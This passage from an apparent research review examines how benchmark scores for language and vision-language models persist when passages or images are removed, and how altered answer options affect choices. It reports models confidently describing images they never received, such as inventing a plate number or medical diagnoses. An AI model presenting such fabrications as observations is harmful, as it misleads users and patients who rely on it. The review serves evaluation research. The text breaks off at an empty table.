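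Asadi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks without images. The results are good evidence about the benchmarks, but most of the prompts demanded a single letter, so it would be unfair to treat each answer as a failure to decline. Their other test, Phantom-0, let the models reply however they liked.

### Removing the passage

Researchers were already deleting parts of passages before Shah and colleagues listed their expectations. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on ten datasets and then tested it on damaged passages. They wanted to know what the datasets require. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an item, *y* for its right answer and *σ* for the removal. Their rule is that if

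$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\sigma(x)) = y,$$

then the item doesn't require whatever *σ* removed.

If even one model can answer a question without the passage, other than by a lucky guess, the question doesn't need the passage. BERT's failure without the passage doesn't show that the question needs it, because another model might still succeed. The score without the passage, corrected for guessing, is therefore a minimum for the share of questions that don't need it, and a stronger model can raise that minimum.

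One test replaced every content word in the passage with an unknown-word token, leaving only punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". BERT still scored above 40% on RACE, on the harder part of ARC, and on SWAG, which asks what happens next in a scene. Guessing would score 25% on all three.

Results were mixed on datasets where the model picks its answer out of the passage. Answers are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many words they share with the right answer. BERT's F1 was only 17.4 on SQuAD but 53.0 on CoQA, a set of questions from conversations. About a fifth of CoQA's questions need only a "yes" or "no", which helps explain the difference.

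They also shuffled all the words of the passage, which lowered scores by 21.3% on average on the multiple-choice datasets and by 55.6% on the others. A shuffled passage still shows which people, places and events it mentions, and that is often enough to choose among four options.

Eltahir and colleagues removed whole passages in 2026. They gave eleven models 380 RACE questions with and without the passages, and switched off the models' reasoning or turned it down where they could. These are seven of the eleven:

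| Model | With the passage | Without it | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3 | 67.4 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8 | 56.1 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6 | 54.2 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 53.4 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 50.0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.7 | 48.4 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 | 47.1 | 36 |

(All figures are percentages, and the retained share uses a chance level of 25%.)

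The average retained share across all eleven models is about 41%, close to RoBERTa's 40% in 2020. This may well be a coincidence, because RoBERTa was trained on RACE and could learn its question writers' habits, whereas the newer models contain far more world knowledge and may have had RACE itself in their training data, since it has been public since 2017.

Gemini 3.8 Flash answered two thirds of the questions correctly without seeing the stories. It may have remembered some of the stories or simply be better at working out what a question writer had in mind, and this run can't distinguish between the two explanations.

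### Removing a long document

QuALITY has between 13 and 20 four-option questions about each of its long articles. Eltahir and colleagues gave 3,972 of these questions to three models without the articles. At least two of the models were right on 49.7% of the questions, compared with 15.6% for independent random guessing. All three were right on 28.8%, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Evidently, even questions about a long article can have one answer that looks more sensible than the rest.

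The researchers dropped the questions that at least two models had answered, and tested eight other models on a sample of the remainder. Removing the article reduced these models' accuracy by a relative 56% on average. They averaged about 78% with the article, so this loss leaves about 34%, and guessing accounts for 25 of those 34 points. More than four fifths of their above-chance accuracy therefore depended on the article.

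Correcting for chance is harder in the pooled format, where a model matches five questions to a single list of 20 options. Without the article, the eight models got roughly 31% right. Picking at random from the full list would give 5%, but a question usually indicates which options belong to it. When the models had the article, between 82% and 97% of their choices were among the question's own four options. If a model can narrow the list nearly as well without the article, it is guessing among four options, and 25% is a better baseline than 5%.

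### Ruling out recall

Memory, cues in the answer options and sensible inference can all raise a score without the passage. A tester can remove the effect of memory by choosing the facts carefully.

The simplest way to ensure that a model hasn't already read the passages is to invent them. Ilse, Jonas and their ferry exist only in the item about them, so a model can't have read about the crossing elsewhere. If it gets many such items right without the passages, it must be using the question, the options or the writer's habits. For example, if the writer often makes characters oversleep, "Thursday" will often be the correct answer. This method works only while the items stay unpublished, since later models may train on them.

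Recent facts work in a similar way. A model without access to a search engine can't have learned about an event that happened after its training data ends, but it may still predict the event. For example, the person already in office is often a good guess for who won an election. The tester also has to recheck the dates for every new model.

Another method is to hide what the words mean. Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in the passage and question with its part of speech and a number, so that a name might become "noun27", and trained BERT on these labels. BERT could no longer use knowledge of the world, but it still reached an F1 of 61.2 on SQuAD by matching patterns of labels.

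It did much worse on HotpotQA, which adds irrelevant paragraphs to the ones that contain the answer. Its F1 was 16.8 but rose to 56.4 when the researchers removed the irrelevant paragraphs. Ruling out recall therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has to understand the passage, although distracting text makes the shortcut harder.

A tester can also use facts that contradict common knowledge. For example, a passage might describe a world where plucked rubber bands glow. Asked what a plucked rubber band produces, a model that reads the passage answers "light", and one that ignores it answers "sound". Without the passage, a model that relies on common knowledge tends to choose a wrong option, so its score can fall below chance. This makes the effect of the passage easy to detect, but it also tests whether the model will accept a strange premise, which is a slightly different skill.

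### Descriptions of absent images

Phantom-0 is a set of 200 questions about images that aren't provided, ten in each of 20 categories such as retinal photographs, number plates and circuit diagrams. Asadi and colleagues sent each question as plain text with no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to questions that also made sense without a picture, such as what phase the moon is in.

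GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers called a reply that did neither a "mirage", meaning a confident description of an image the model never received.

All the models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

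The replies could be very specific. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked which celestial object a picture showed, GPT-4.1 described Saturn, Gemini-3-Pro described Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

Replies like these fail on all three views of the task, because nobody can know the number on a plate in a missing photograph, and a guess should be labelled as one.

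The measure is a little imprecise. GPT-5 checked whether the reply contained a warning but not whether it described a picture, so an answer from general knowledge would also have counted as a mirage. The measure would have missed a made-up description that included one hesitant phrase.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment.

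The bias towards disease is harder to interpret than the mirages themselves. The prompt stated that there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis. People seldom send a doctor a picture of a mole that doesn't worry them, so disease may be a reasonable guess about the sender. Presenting that guess as a reading of a missing image is still unacceptable.

### Benchmark scores without the images

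Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with the images or videos removed. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three are general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, without correcting for chance. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones were towards the top.

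The researchers suggest that medicine is especially open to this because so much of it depends on statistics, such as how common a disease is. Some medical questions also include a written description of the case. A model that infers the likely diagnosis from the patient's symptoms is doing something useful, although it isn't using a scan.

GPT-5.1 kept between 45% and 57% of its above-chance accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The published counts allow the same calculation for two Gemini models:

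| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 35 |

(All figures are percentages. The chance level is 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two.)

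Gemini-3-Pro scored higher than its predecessor with the images and lower without them on all three benchmarks. It may depend more on the images. It may also have declined to answer more often despite the instructions, but the counts of correct answers don't show how often it declined.

The table also contradicts one of the study's main claims, that for "every model–benchmark pair tested", accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points.

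The counts come from a later part of the study, which used them to filter the benchmarks. The prompt there may have been different, for example in whether it named the benchmark, and that could be responsible.

The MMMU-Pro scores are surprising because the benchmark's creators had removed questions that text-only models could answer. Eltahir and colleagues found similar results with nine open-weight models. On a ten-option version, where chance is 10%, the models scored between 21.6% and 33.0% without the images and kept between 47% and 59% of their above-chance accuracy. The original filter seems to have done little to stop later models from answering without the images.

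(Asadi and colleagues describe their MMMU-Pro questions as having four options. If they in fact used the ten-option version, Gemini-3-Pro's retained share would be 49% instead of 35%.)

Removing the frames from Video-MME had a similar effect. The same nine models lost 34% of their accuracy on average, falling from about 62% with the video to about 41% without it, which is still above the 25% expected from guessing.

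### The text-only radiology model

ReXVQA has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the training questions and their answers. On a held-out test set, this model beat every multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of the explanations it wrote for its answers were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

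The model is unlikely to have recalled the test questions, because Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, about nine months before ReXVQA, and the researchers kept the test questions out of the fine-tuning. But it could still learn which answers to ReXVQA's questions tend to be right. If a certain kind of finding is usually the right option in the training set, it will usually be right in the test set too, because both sets come from the same source. The study doesn't identify which patterns mattered most.

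The comparison with radiologists is unfair because only the model had trained on 100,000 questions with their answers. It was predicting answers from what it had learned about the benchmark, while the radiologists were reading X-rays.

The result shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, but not that the large multimodal models got their scores this way. They may never have trained on these questions, and they scored lower than the model that had.

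### Near zero without the image

Singla and colleagues got a very different result. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each of 540 images from existing benchmarks, and told it not to describe or hint at what was in the picture. The questions have no answer options, so the model being tested answers in its own words, and another model compares its answer with the right one.

Six fairly small open-weight models scored 1.5% to 9.4% on the new questions without the images. Their accuracy on the original benchmark questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. The researchers conclude that nobody could answer these questions from the text alone.

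That is nearly right for the six models. But the researchers didn't test the larger commercial models without images, partly because of the cost. By Sugawara and colleagues' rule, six failures don't prove that a stronger model would fail too. The scores also count refusals as wrong answers, so they don't show whether the models guessed wrong or declined to answer.

The new questions were also harder, which lowers scores both with and without images. A low score without images therefore doesn't by itself show that the questions depend more on the image. Chance is close to zero for open questions, so dividing the score without images by the score with them gives the share of accuracy a model keeps. InternVL3.5-8B kept 13% on the original questions (6.7 out of 50.2) and 31% on one of the new sets (9.1 out of 28.9), although Singla and colleagues meant the new questions to depend more on the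 image.

### "No" to everything

Lan and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on POPE, which asks whether a photograph contains a particular object. Half of the right answers are "yes". Some of the models can't run without a picture, so the "no image" condition used a plain black one. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 57% in this condition.

In one run of 300 questions, the models could also answer "unknown". LLaVA-1.5-7B and three Qwen3 models answered "no" to every question and scored exactly 50%. Gemma-3-12B also scored 50%, but it answered "yes" to 36% of the questions, whether or not the object was in the original photograph.

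A black image doesn't contain a baseball glove, so a model that answers "no" when asked if there is one has described its input correctly. Such answers are still marked wrong half the time because they are scored against the answer key for the original photographs.

Two models that had behaved identically on the yes/no questions behaved very differently when Lan and colleagues asked them to describe images from another benchmark, AMBER. With a black picture, 95.5% of Qwen3-8B's descriptions mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the original image, compared with 5.1% of Qwen3-32B's. The researchers warn that such extreme figures may partly reflect how AMBER scores unusual replies. Even so, the difference suggests that the yes/no answers are weak evidence that all four models had noticed the black picture.

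With the black picture, the same seven models scored between 38% and 51% on A-OKVQA, whose four-option questions draw on knowledge of the world. Guessing would give 25%. The study describes all its scores without images as near chance, which is true of POPE but not of A-OKVQA.

### Above 95% with noise

In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores. Their benchmark, ContraSense, pairs computer-generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a burning ice cube, with five-option questions. For comparison, they made a set of ordinary pictures and questions in much the same way. They then replaced every picture with random noise and tested eight models, the newest being GPT-4.1.

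The models averaged more than 95% on the ordinary items, where guessing would give 20%, but did much worse on the ContraSense items. The strange pictures made common sense unreliable, just as a passage about glowing rubber bands would.

The 95% covers only the commonsense reasoning questions, one of the six question types. Lin and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a picture of a camel and a question about where camels live. A model can answer "desert" from general knowledge about camels, without using the picture.

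The gap between the two sets may also come from uneven checking. Five people checked the ContraSense items and removed those that a model could answer by reasoning from the text. If the ordinary items didn't go through the same check, some of them may have been badly written.

Refusals don't explain the high score. The grading program counted a reply without an option letter as A, so a model that refused every question would have scored only about 20% if the right answers were evenly spread across the options.

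### Why the scores differ so much

| Items | In place of the image | Form of answer | Chance | Score without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions on 540 images | Nothing | Free text | Near 0 | 1.5–9.4 |
| POPE | Black picture | Yes or no | 50 | 50–57 |
| A-OKVQA | Black picture | Four options | 25 | 38–51 |
| MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM, MMMU-Pro | Nothing | Four or five options | 20–25 | 32–50 |
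| ContraSense's ordinary items, one question type | Noise | Five options | 20 | Above 95 on average |

(All scores are percentages.)

Three questions about one photograph of a bus could produce almost this whole range. "What number is on the front?" has hundreds of possible answers, and the wording favours none of them. A guesser has an even chance of answering "Is there a bus?" correctly. A guesser would hardly need the photograph to answer "What do people use this vehicle for?" if "carrying passengers" were one of five options.

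The answer format sets the chance level and determines how much the options help the model. A model with only partial information about the answer can often select it from a list but would have difficulty generating it without one.

A question's wording matters because it can describe the image. Gemini-2.5-Pro was instructed to avoid this when it wrote the questions about the 540 images, but a medical question may describe much of the case before it mentions the scan.

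Prior knowledge matters most when the picture shows something typical. The best evidence for this is the difference between the results on POPE and A-OKVQA, which used the same models and the same black picture. But the benchmarks differ in both format and the knowledge they call on, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A cleaner test would ask for the same fact about the same image in all three formats.

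The choice of model probably contributes too, since the six models that scored below 10% were small, while the ones that did well on the medical benchmarks were among the strongest of their time. But even strong models don't score highly on every benchmark without the context. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 59% of its above-chance accuracy on RACE without the passages, but only 12% on the two-option questions in *HumanVQA* without the photographs.

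## Making a wrong option less plausible

In a monotonicity check, the tester makes one wrong option less plausible and leaves the rest of the item unchanged. This removes nothing needed to answer the question, so the tester expects the model to still answer correctly every item it got right before.

### The condition on scores

Suppose a model gives every option a score and picks the highest. Let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the scores before the change, $s'_1, \dots, s'_k$ the scores after it, and *m* the wrong option that the tester made worse. A right answer is certain to stay right if

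$$s'_m \le s_m \qquad \text{and} \qquad s'_j = s_j \ \text{ for every } j \ne m$$

The right option beat every rival before the change. Afterwards it has the same score, and no rival has a higher one.

Here are some invented scores for the ferry item, with the softmax probabilities they produce, before and after "Saturday" becomes "a sandwich":

| Option | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
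|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.0 | 21% | 1.0 | 24% |
| Tuesday | 0.0 | 8% | 0.0 | 9% |
| Thursday | 2.0 | 58% | 2.0 | 66% |
| Saturday, then a sandwich | 0.5 | 13% | −3.0 | 0.4% |

The probability that Saturday loses goes to the other options in proportion, so Thursday stays 2.7 times as likely as Monday.

A model that scores each option separately, like the RoBERTa model of 2020, always meets the second half of the condition, because Monday's score doesn't depend on option (D). It can still fail the first half. If "a sandwich" scored 2.5, for example, it would win with 52%. So when such a model goes from a right answer to a wrong one in this check, it must have switched to the altered option.

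### Models that see the whole list

A model that reads all the options in one prompt can violate either half. It might score the sandwich at −3 but also, because the list now looks odd, lower Thursday to 1.2 and raise Monday to 1.4. It would then answer "Monday", even though the wording of those two options hasn't changed.

Choice theory has a closely related condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on which other options are listed. Removing an option is the extreme case of making it less plausible, so tests that add or remove options are also relevant.

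Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They gave it a short text with the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option, such as a news topic when the text was a customer's message to a bank. The news topic got at most 0.1% of the probability, but it still shifted the odds between the other two up or down by a factor of about 1.2, after the researchers allowed for variation between identical calls.

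The same test was run on two other models. The odds from Kev-4B, which scores options separately, changed by only 1–3%. The odds from a small Qwen model with all the options in its prompt changed by a factor of two to three. These figures cover only cases where both labels started with at least a 5% probability.

Across all the banking messages, adding an option that was neither right nor a paraphrase of the rival changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases, compared with 1% between identical calls. Accuracy barely moved because some choices changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed these changes.

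The shift can also go in the direction that violates monotonicity. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, a small model that also reads all its options together. Each doubling of the number of options multiplied the odds of the right option against a fixed rival by between 1.3 and 8. Removing wrong options would therefore shrink the right option's lead over that rival. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the same effect with a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the unpopular answer "not at all important" might cut the odds of "very important" against "not very important" from 12:1 to 5:1.

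### The question as an answer to itself

The alteration that Shah and colleagues used was much less gentle than a sandwich. They changed one wrong option in each item in two steps:

1. The text of the option becomes the question itself.
2. The context for that option becomes ten copies of the question, which roughly matches the length of an ordinary context.

If option (D) in the ferry item were altered, its sequence would contain only the question "On which day did Jonas cross to the island?" repeated twelve times. The sequences for Monday, Tuesday and Thursday would not change and would still include the passage.

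They ran this on their usual RoBERTa models and on a second set that they had trained to judge each option true or false:

| Dataset | Usual training, intact | Usual training, altered | True/false training, intact | True/false training, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 84.8 | 45.8 | 83.9 | 75.1 |
| ARISTO | 78.3 | 25.4 | 75.5 | 41.6 |
| QASC | 85.2 | 7.9 | 84.1 | 11.1 |

(All figures are percentages.)

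With the usual training, the QASC model lost at least 716 of its roughly 789 right answers. Since it scores options separately, it must have picked the copied question in each of those cases. Its accuracy fell below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, although the right option and its supporting sentences were still in the input.

### What the training loss explains

The usual loss, $-\log p_g$ for the right option *g*, depends only on the differences between the scores. It is therefore the same whether the right option scores 5 and the rest score 0, or the right option scores −8 and the rest score −13. In the second case, the model would choose a strange new option even if it scored only −5.

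Shah and colleagues' alternative treats each option as a separate true/false question. Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, later studied the same idea on a wider range of datasets. With $q_i$ for the probability that option *i* is true, the loss is

$$L = -\log q_g - \sum_{i \ne g} \log (1 - q_i)$$

This loss constrains the absolute values of the scores as well as their order. The right option has to score as true on its own, so an altered option can no longer be chosen just for scoring higher than the others.

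On RACE, changing the loss cut the fall in accuracy from 39.0 points to 8.8, so most of the failure seems to come from training that only ranks the options against each other. On QASC, the fall only shrank from 77.3 points to 73.0, so the true/false model must have rated the copied question as more likely to be true than the right answer on nearly three quarters of the items.

Word overlap is a good explanation for the difference. Because of how the search engine chose the contexts in QASC and ARISTO, a context that shares many words with the question and its option is real evidence for that option. A model can profit from learning this under either loss, and the copied question matches its context perfectly. In RACE, all four options share one passage, so the overlap between question and passage is the same for each and can't help the model choose. (The wording of an option can still overlap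 more or less with the passage.)

Another possible cause is that QASC has seven wrong options for every right one, which trains a true/false model to answer "false" most of the time. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way on QASC without retrieved sentences labeled all eight options false on 37% of the items. On those items, a copied question could be chosen without a high score for "true". But this could hardly explain a loss on 73% of the items, especially since Shah and colleagues' model also had the retrieved sentences.

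True/false training isn't always better on ordinary items. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, it lowered full accuracy by between 0.9 and 2.8 points. Ghosal and colleagues found that it helped on most datasets but did worse when the options were nearly identical, where comparing them directly is useful.

### A lure as well as a worse option

The copied question adds no evidence, so it is fair to expect a model to reject it. But unlike an ordinary bad option, it shares as many words as possible with the question and context, and nothing like it occurred in training. A model might handle the sandwich option correctly and still be misled by the copied question. The check therefore tests together both monotonicity and resistance to a *lure*, an option whose surface features make the model more likely to choose it.

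Shah and colleagues didn't run a control that would separate the effect of overlap from that of oddness, such as twelve copies of a question from another item. On RACE, the true/false version mostly rejected the copies, so oddness alone doesn't always fool a model. Overlap is the more likely cause on QASC, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring the effect of a lure by itself. They had GPT-4o lengthen one wrong option without adding anything that helped to answer the question. For example, "Berlin" as the capital of France gained a clause about its culture and landmarks. The option was as wrong as before, but GPT-4o's score on MMLU fell from 85.2% to 83.3%, Qwen2.5 72B's from 85.4% to 75.6%, and Qwen2.5 1.5B's from 60.3% to 36.3%. None of these models wrote out its reasoning first. Such failures come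 from the added length, so a monotonicity check that happens to lengthen an option will also detect them.

### Replacing the wrong options

Song and Park tried a gentler change in their 2026 study of three small open models. They replaced all the wrong options with unrelated city names, and accuracy rose on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Original options | City names |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4 | 99.7 |
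| CommonsenseQA | 83.4 | 99.1 |
| HellaSwag | 73.3 | 98.5 |
| MMLU | 60.2 | 98.6 |

This is the direction monotonicity predicts, but the test is very easy to pass. In most items, the right answer is the only option that isn't a city, so a model could find it without reading the question. Masking the question as well would show how much of the 99% depends on the question.

The researchers also examined the 30 items that the models still failed. The city names caused 21 of these failures. Fifteen of the 21 questions asked for an exception, such as which option is *not* part of an atom, so Paris was a correct answer. In the other six, a city happened to fit, as Tokyo does for a question about where to go to try blowfish. The remaining nine failures may reflect faults in the benchmark. In one, a spreadsheet had converted the probability 1/6 to "6-Jan".

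*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) avoided the odd-one-out problem by taking the replacements from other items in the same medical benchmark. The test used 175 five-option questions that can't be answered without an image. Replacing all four wrong options raised GPT-5's accuracy with the image from 66.3% to 90.9% and lowered its accuracy without the image from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is chance for five options.

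Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that the model relies on learned links between questions and options. The fall may also have occurred because the random replacements removed hints in the original options about the picture. People who write exam questions tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so a set of four skin diseases and one fracture suggests that the picture shows skin.

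Either way, the fall isn't a clear breach of monotonicity. If the question is only "What is the diagnosis?" and there is no image, a diagnosis from another item is no worse than the one it replaced. A monotonicity check makes sense only when the model's input is enough for the new option to be recognizably worse.

Replacing the wrong options also has a large effect on more recent models. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images of cells, tested GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6 on 300 questions with different sets of wrong options. When newly generated wrong options replaced the released ones, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 90.0% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 48.3% to 91.3% for Grok-4.6. Both models did better on average with the weaker wrong options, but an average can't show whether they also lost some answers that they had right before.

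### Adding wrong options

Replacing plausible wrong options makes a question easier, which can hide any drop in accuracy that the replacements cause. Ivanov and Volkov (2025) kept the four original options of WMDP-Bio and added city names as extra options in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*. Going from four options to ten lowered accuracy by 9–13% of its original value, and going to 26 lowered it by 11–17%.

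Guessing among more options doesn't explain a fall of that size for a strong model. A model that knew the answers to 80% of the items and guessed the rest at random would score 85% with four options. With ten, it would still score 82% even if it guessed the cities as often as the original options, a relative loss of under 4%. So the cities probably led the stronger models to miss some items they knew the answers to. The accuracies don't show whether the models picked cities or switched to another of the original options. Ivanov and Volkov didn't test reasoning models, which they expected to be more resistant.

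Other studies found smaller effects. Jev's accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 81.4% when Rajput and colleagues increased the options from two to 255 by adding labels from unrelated subjects. When they added labels from the same subject first, it fell only to 83.9%. BERT's accuracy on QASC fell from 86.4% to 83.3% when Khot and colleagues increased the options from four to eight, using randomly drawn wrong answers. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) varied the number of wrong options in MMLU-Pro from one to nine and found only a slight decline for most recent models. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant difference between five and eleven options for GPT-4o on school mathematics, but a significant one on bAbI.

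Each added option gives a model another chance to go wrong, even if it scores every option separately, so a small fall in these tests isn't a failure of monotonicity. Replacing a single wrong option is the cleaner test because the number of options stays the same.

### Separating the two effects

To measure monotonicity and resistance to a lure separately, a tester can write four versions of the same wrong option. They vary whether it makes sense and whether it shares words with the question, and keep the length about equal. For "Saturday" in the ferry item, they could be:

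| | Few words shared with the question | Many words shared |
|---|---|---|
| Still a possible answer | Saturday, which comes just before Sunday | Saturday, the day Jonas crossed to the island |
| Not an answer at all | How many eggs does this recipe need? | On which day did Jonas cross to the island? |

Moving down the left column makes the option worse without adding a lure, so if a model gets fewer questions right there, that is evidence against monotonicity. Moving from left to right adds the lure but keeps the option about as bad. The bottom right cell contains Shah and colleagues' altered option. If a model fails only in that cell and the one above it, the problem is word overlap.

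Where each option has its own context, the tester should first change only the option, then change both the option and its context. Shah and colleagues changed the two together, so their results don't show which change hurt the model's performance.

The setup matters as much as the wording. The tester should pick the wrong option at random, keep it in the same position in all four versions, and leave out questions that ask for an exception. Someone also has to check that the new text isn't correct by accident.

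The result to report is the number of right answers lost, because accuracy can rise even when a model breaks the condition. Suppose a model gets 300 of 400 items right, and in 35 of its mistakes it chose the option that the tester will make less plausible. After the change, it gets 20 of those 35 right but gets 12 of the original 300 wrong. Accuracy rises from 75% to 77% despite the 12 violations. Running the unchanged items twice shows how many of the 12 to expect from random variation.

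When the change makes a model lose a correct answer, the tester should also record which option the model chose instead. If it chose the altered option, it scored that option too highly. If it chose another wrong option, the change affected its scores for the unaltered options, which can happen only if the model reads the options together.

Many language models can be tested in both ways. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, describes a multiple-choice format, in which the model sees a labelled list, and a cloze format, which scores each answer's text separately by its probability. Losses that occur only with the list suggest that the options are interfering with one another. The cloze format needs some care in this test. Longer answers have lower total probabilities, so testers usually divide by length, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) notes. A language model that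 has just read a question is also likely to assign a very high probability to a repetition of it, so the copied question would score well for a reason unrelated to answering.

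## What a high or low score does not prove

When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages from RACE, their models kept 57% of their original accuracy. This does not prove that the models ignore the passage for more than half of their right answers. If accuracy had fallen to chance, that would not have proved that RACE is a sound test of reading.

### Models that read but can also remember

Two hypothetical models can both name the capital of Poland from memory. The "reader" searches the passage for the answer and uses memory only if there is no passage. The "non-reader" always answers from memory.

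| Model | Passage names Warsaw | No passage | Passage names London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Warsaw | Warsaw | London |
| Non-reader | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |

A reading check compares only the first two conditions, where the models give identical answers. Telling the models apart requires a passage that supports a different answer.

The drop in accuracy sets a minimum for how often the context affects a model's answers. RoBERTa's accuracy on RACE fell 35.7 points without the passage, so removing the passage must have changed its answer on at least 35.7% of the questions. For questions it got right both times, we can't tell from the scores whether it used the passage when it had it.

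Many real models follow a passage that contradicts what they have memorized. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Without the false statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named the right capital at least 85% of the time. With it, the 31 models gave the memorized answer only 30% of the time on average. Some of the 31 were smaller and had memorized fewer capitals, which lowers that average a little, but the larger models plainly had memorized an answer and often didn't use it.

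How often a model answers from memory rather than from its context depends heavily on the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, an older model, putting 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler lowered that share in some other model families. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context isn't a stable property of a model. Seeing a model follow one false statement shows that it can use its context, but not how often it does so with other prompts.

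Longer passages give mixed results too. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) tested passages written to support a false answer on items where the model had given a definite, different answer without any passage. The passage alone switched the model to the false answer on 41% of these items for a Llama model, 53% for a Mistral model and 41% for a Gemma model. Each model followed the passage on many items and did not follow it on many others, so a label such as "ignores its context" wouldn't describe any of them.

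A right answer after a removal can also come from something other than memory. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which give sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations and ask the solver to translate new ones. They deleted the one example sentence from each puzzle whose loss should damage the most questions. In a puzzle on Pali, for instance, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it.

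Three leading language models were told to decline when the information was insufficient, but they rarely did, and they often answered correctly even when the missing example seemed essential. They may have remembered the puzzles, which had been published, or known some of the languages. They may also have worked out the missing word from related forms elsewhere in the puzzle, since the method for finding essential examples only matches whole words. Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to know which explanation is right. None of them implies that the models ignored the deleted example when it was there.

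### Editing the context to change the answer

The most direct test of this kind comes from natural language inference, where a model gets a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The premise corresponds to the context in question answering.

SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, has well-known artifacts. Its premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label, often using words that give the label away. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that a RoBERTa model trained on the hypotheses alone got 70% right. RoBERTa got 91% when it also had the premises.

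They wanted to know whether the model trained on full items could override the artifacts. They chose items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple model that counts short word sequences had got right, since these were likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise put the girl and the ox in a lush green field, so the label was contradiction. The new premise put them in the Sahara, which changed the label to entailment.

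They did this for 300 SNLI items, 50 for each possible change of label. They also did it for 300 items from δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more likely (a strengthener) or less likely (a weakener). For these items, they rewrote the hypothesis and kept the third sentence. For example, "Blackout curtains cover the windows" weakens the claim that a concert is taking place at night but strengthens the claim that it is taking place during the day. One researcher wrote all the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was 0.78 on SNLI and 0.76 on δ-SNLI, where 1 is perfect.

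| Label before the edit | Label after the edit | Accuracy on the new label |
|---|---|---|
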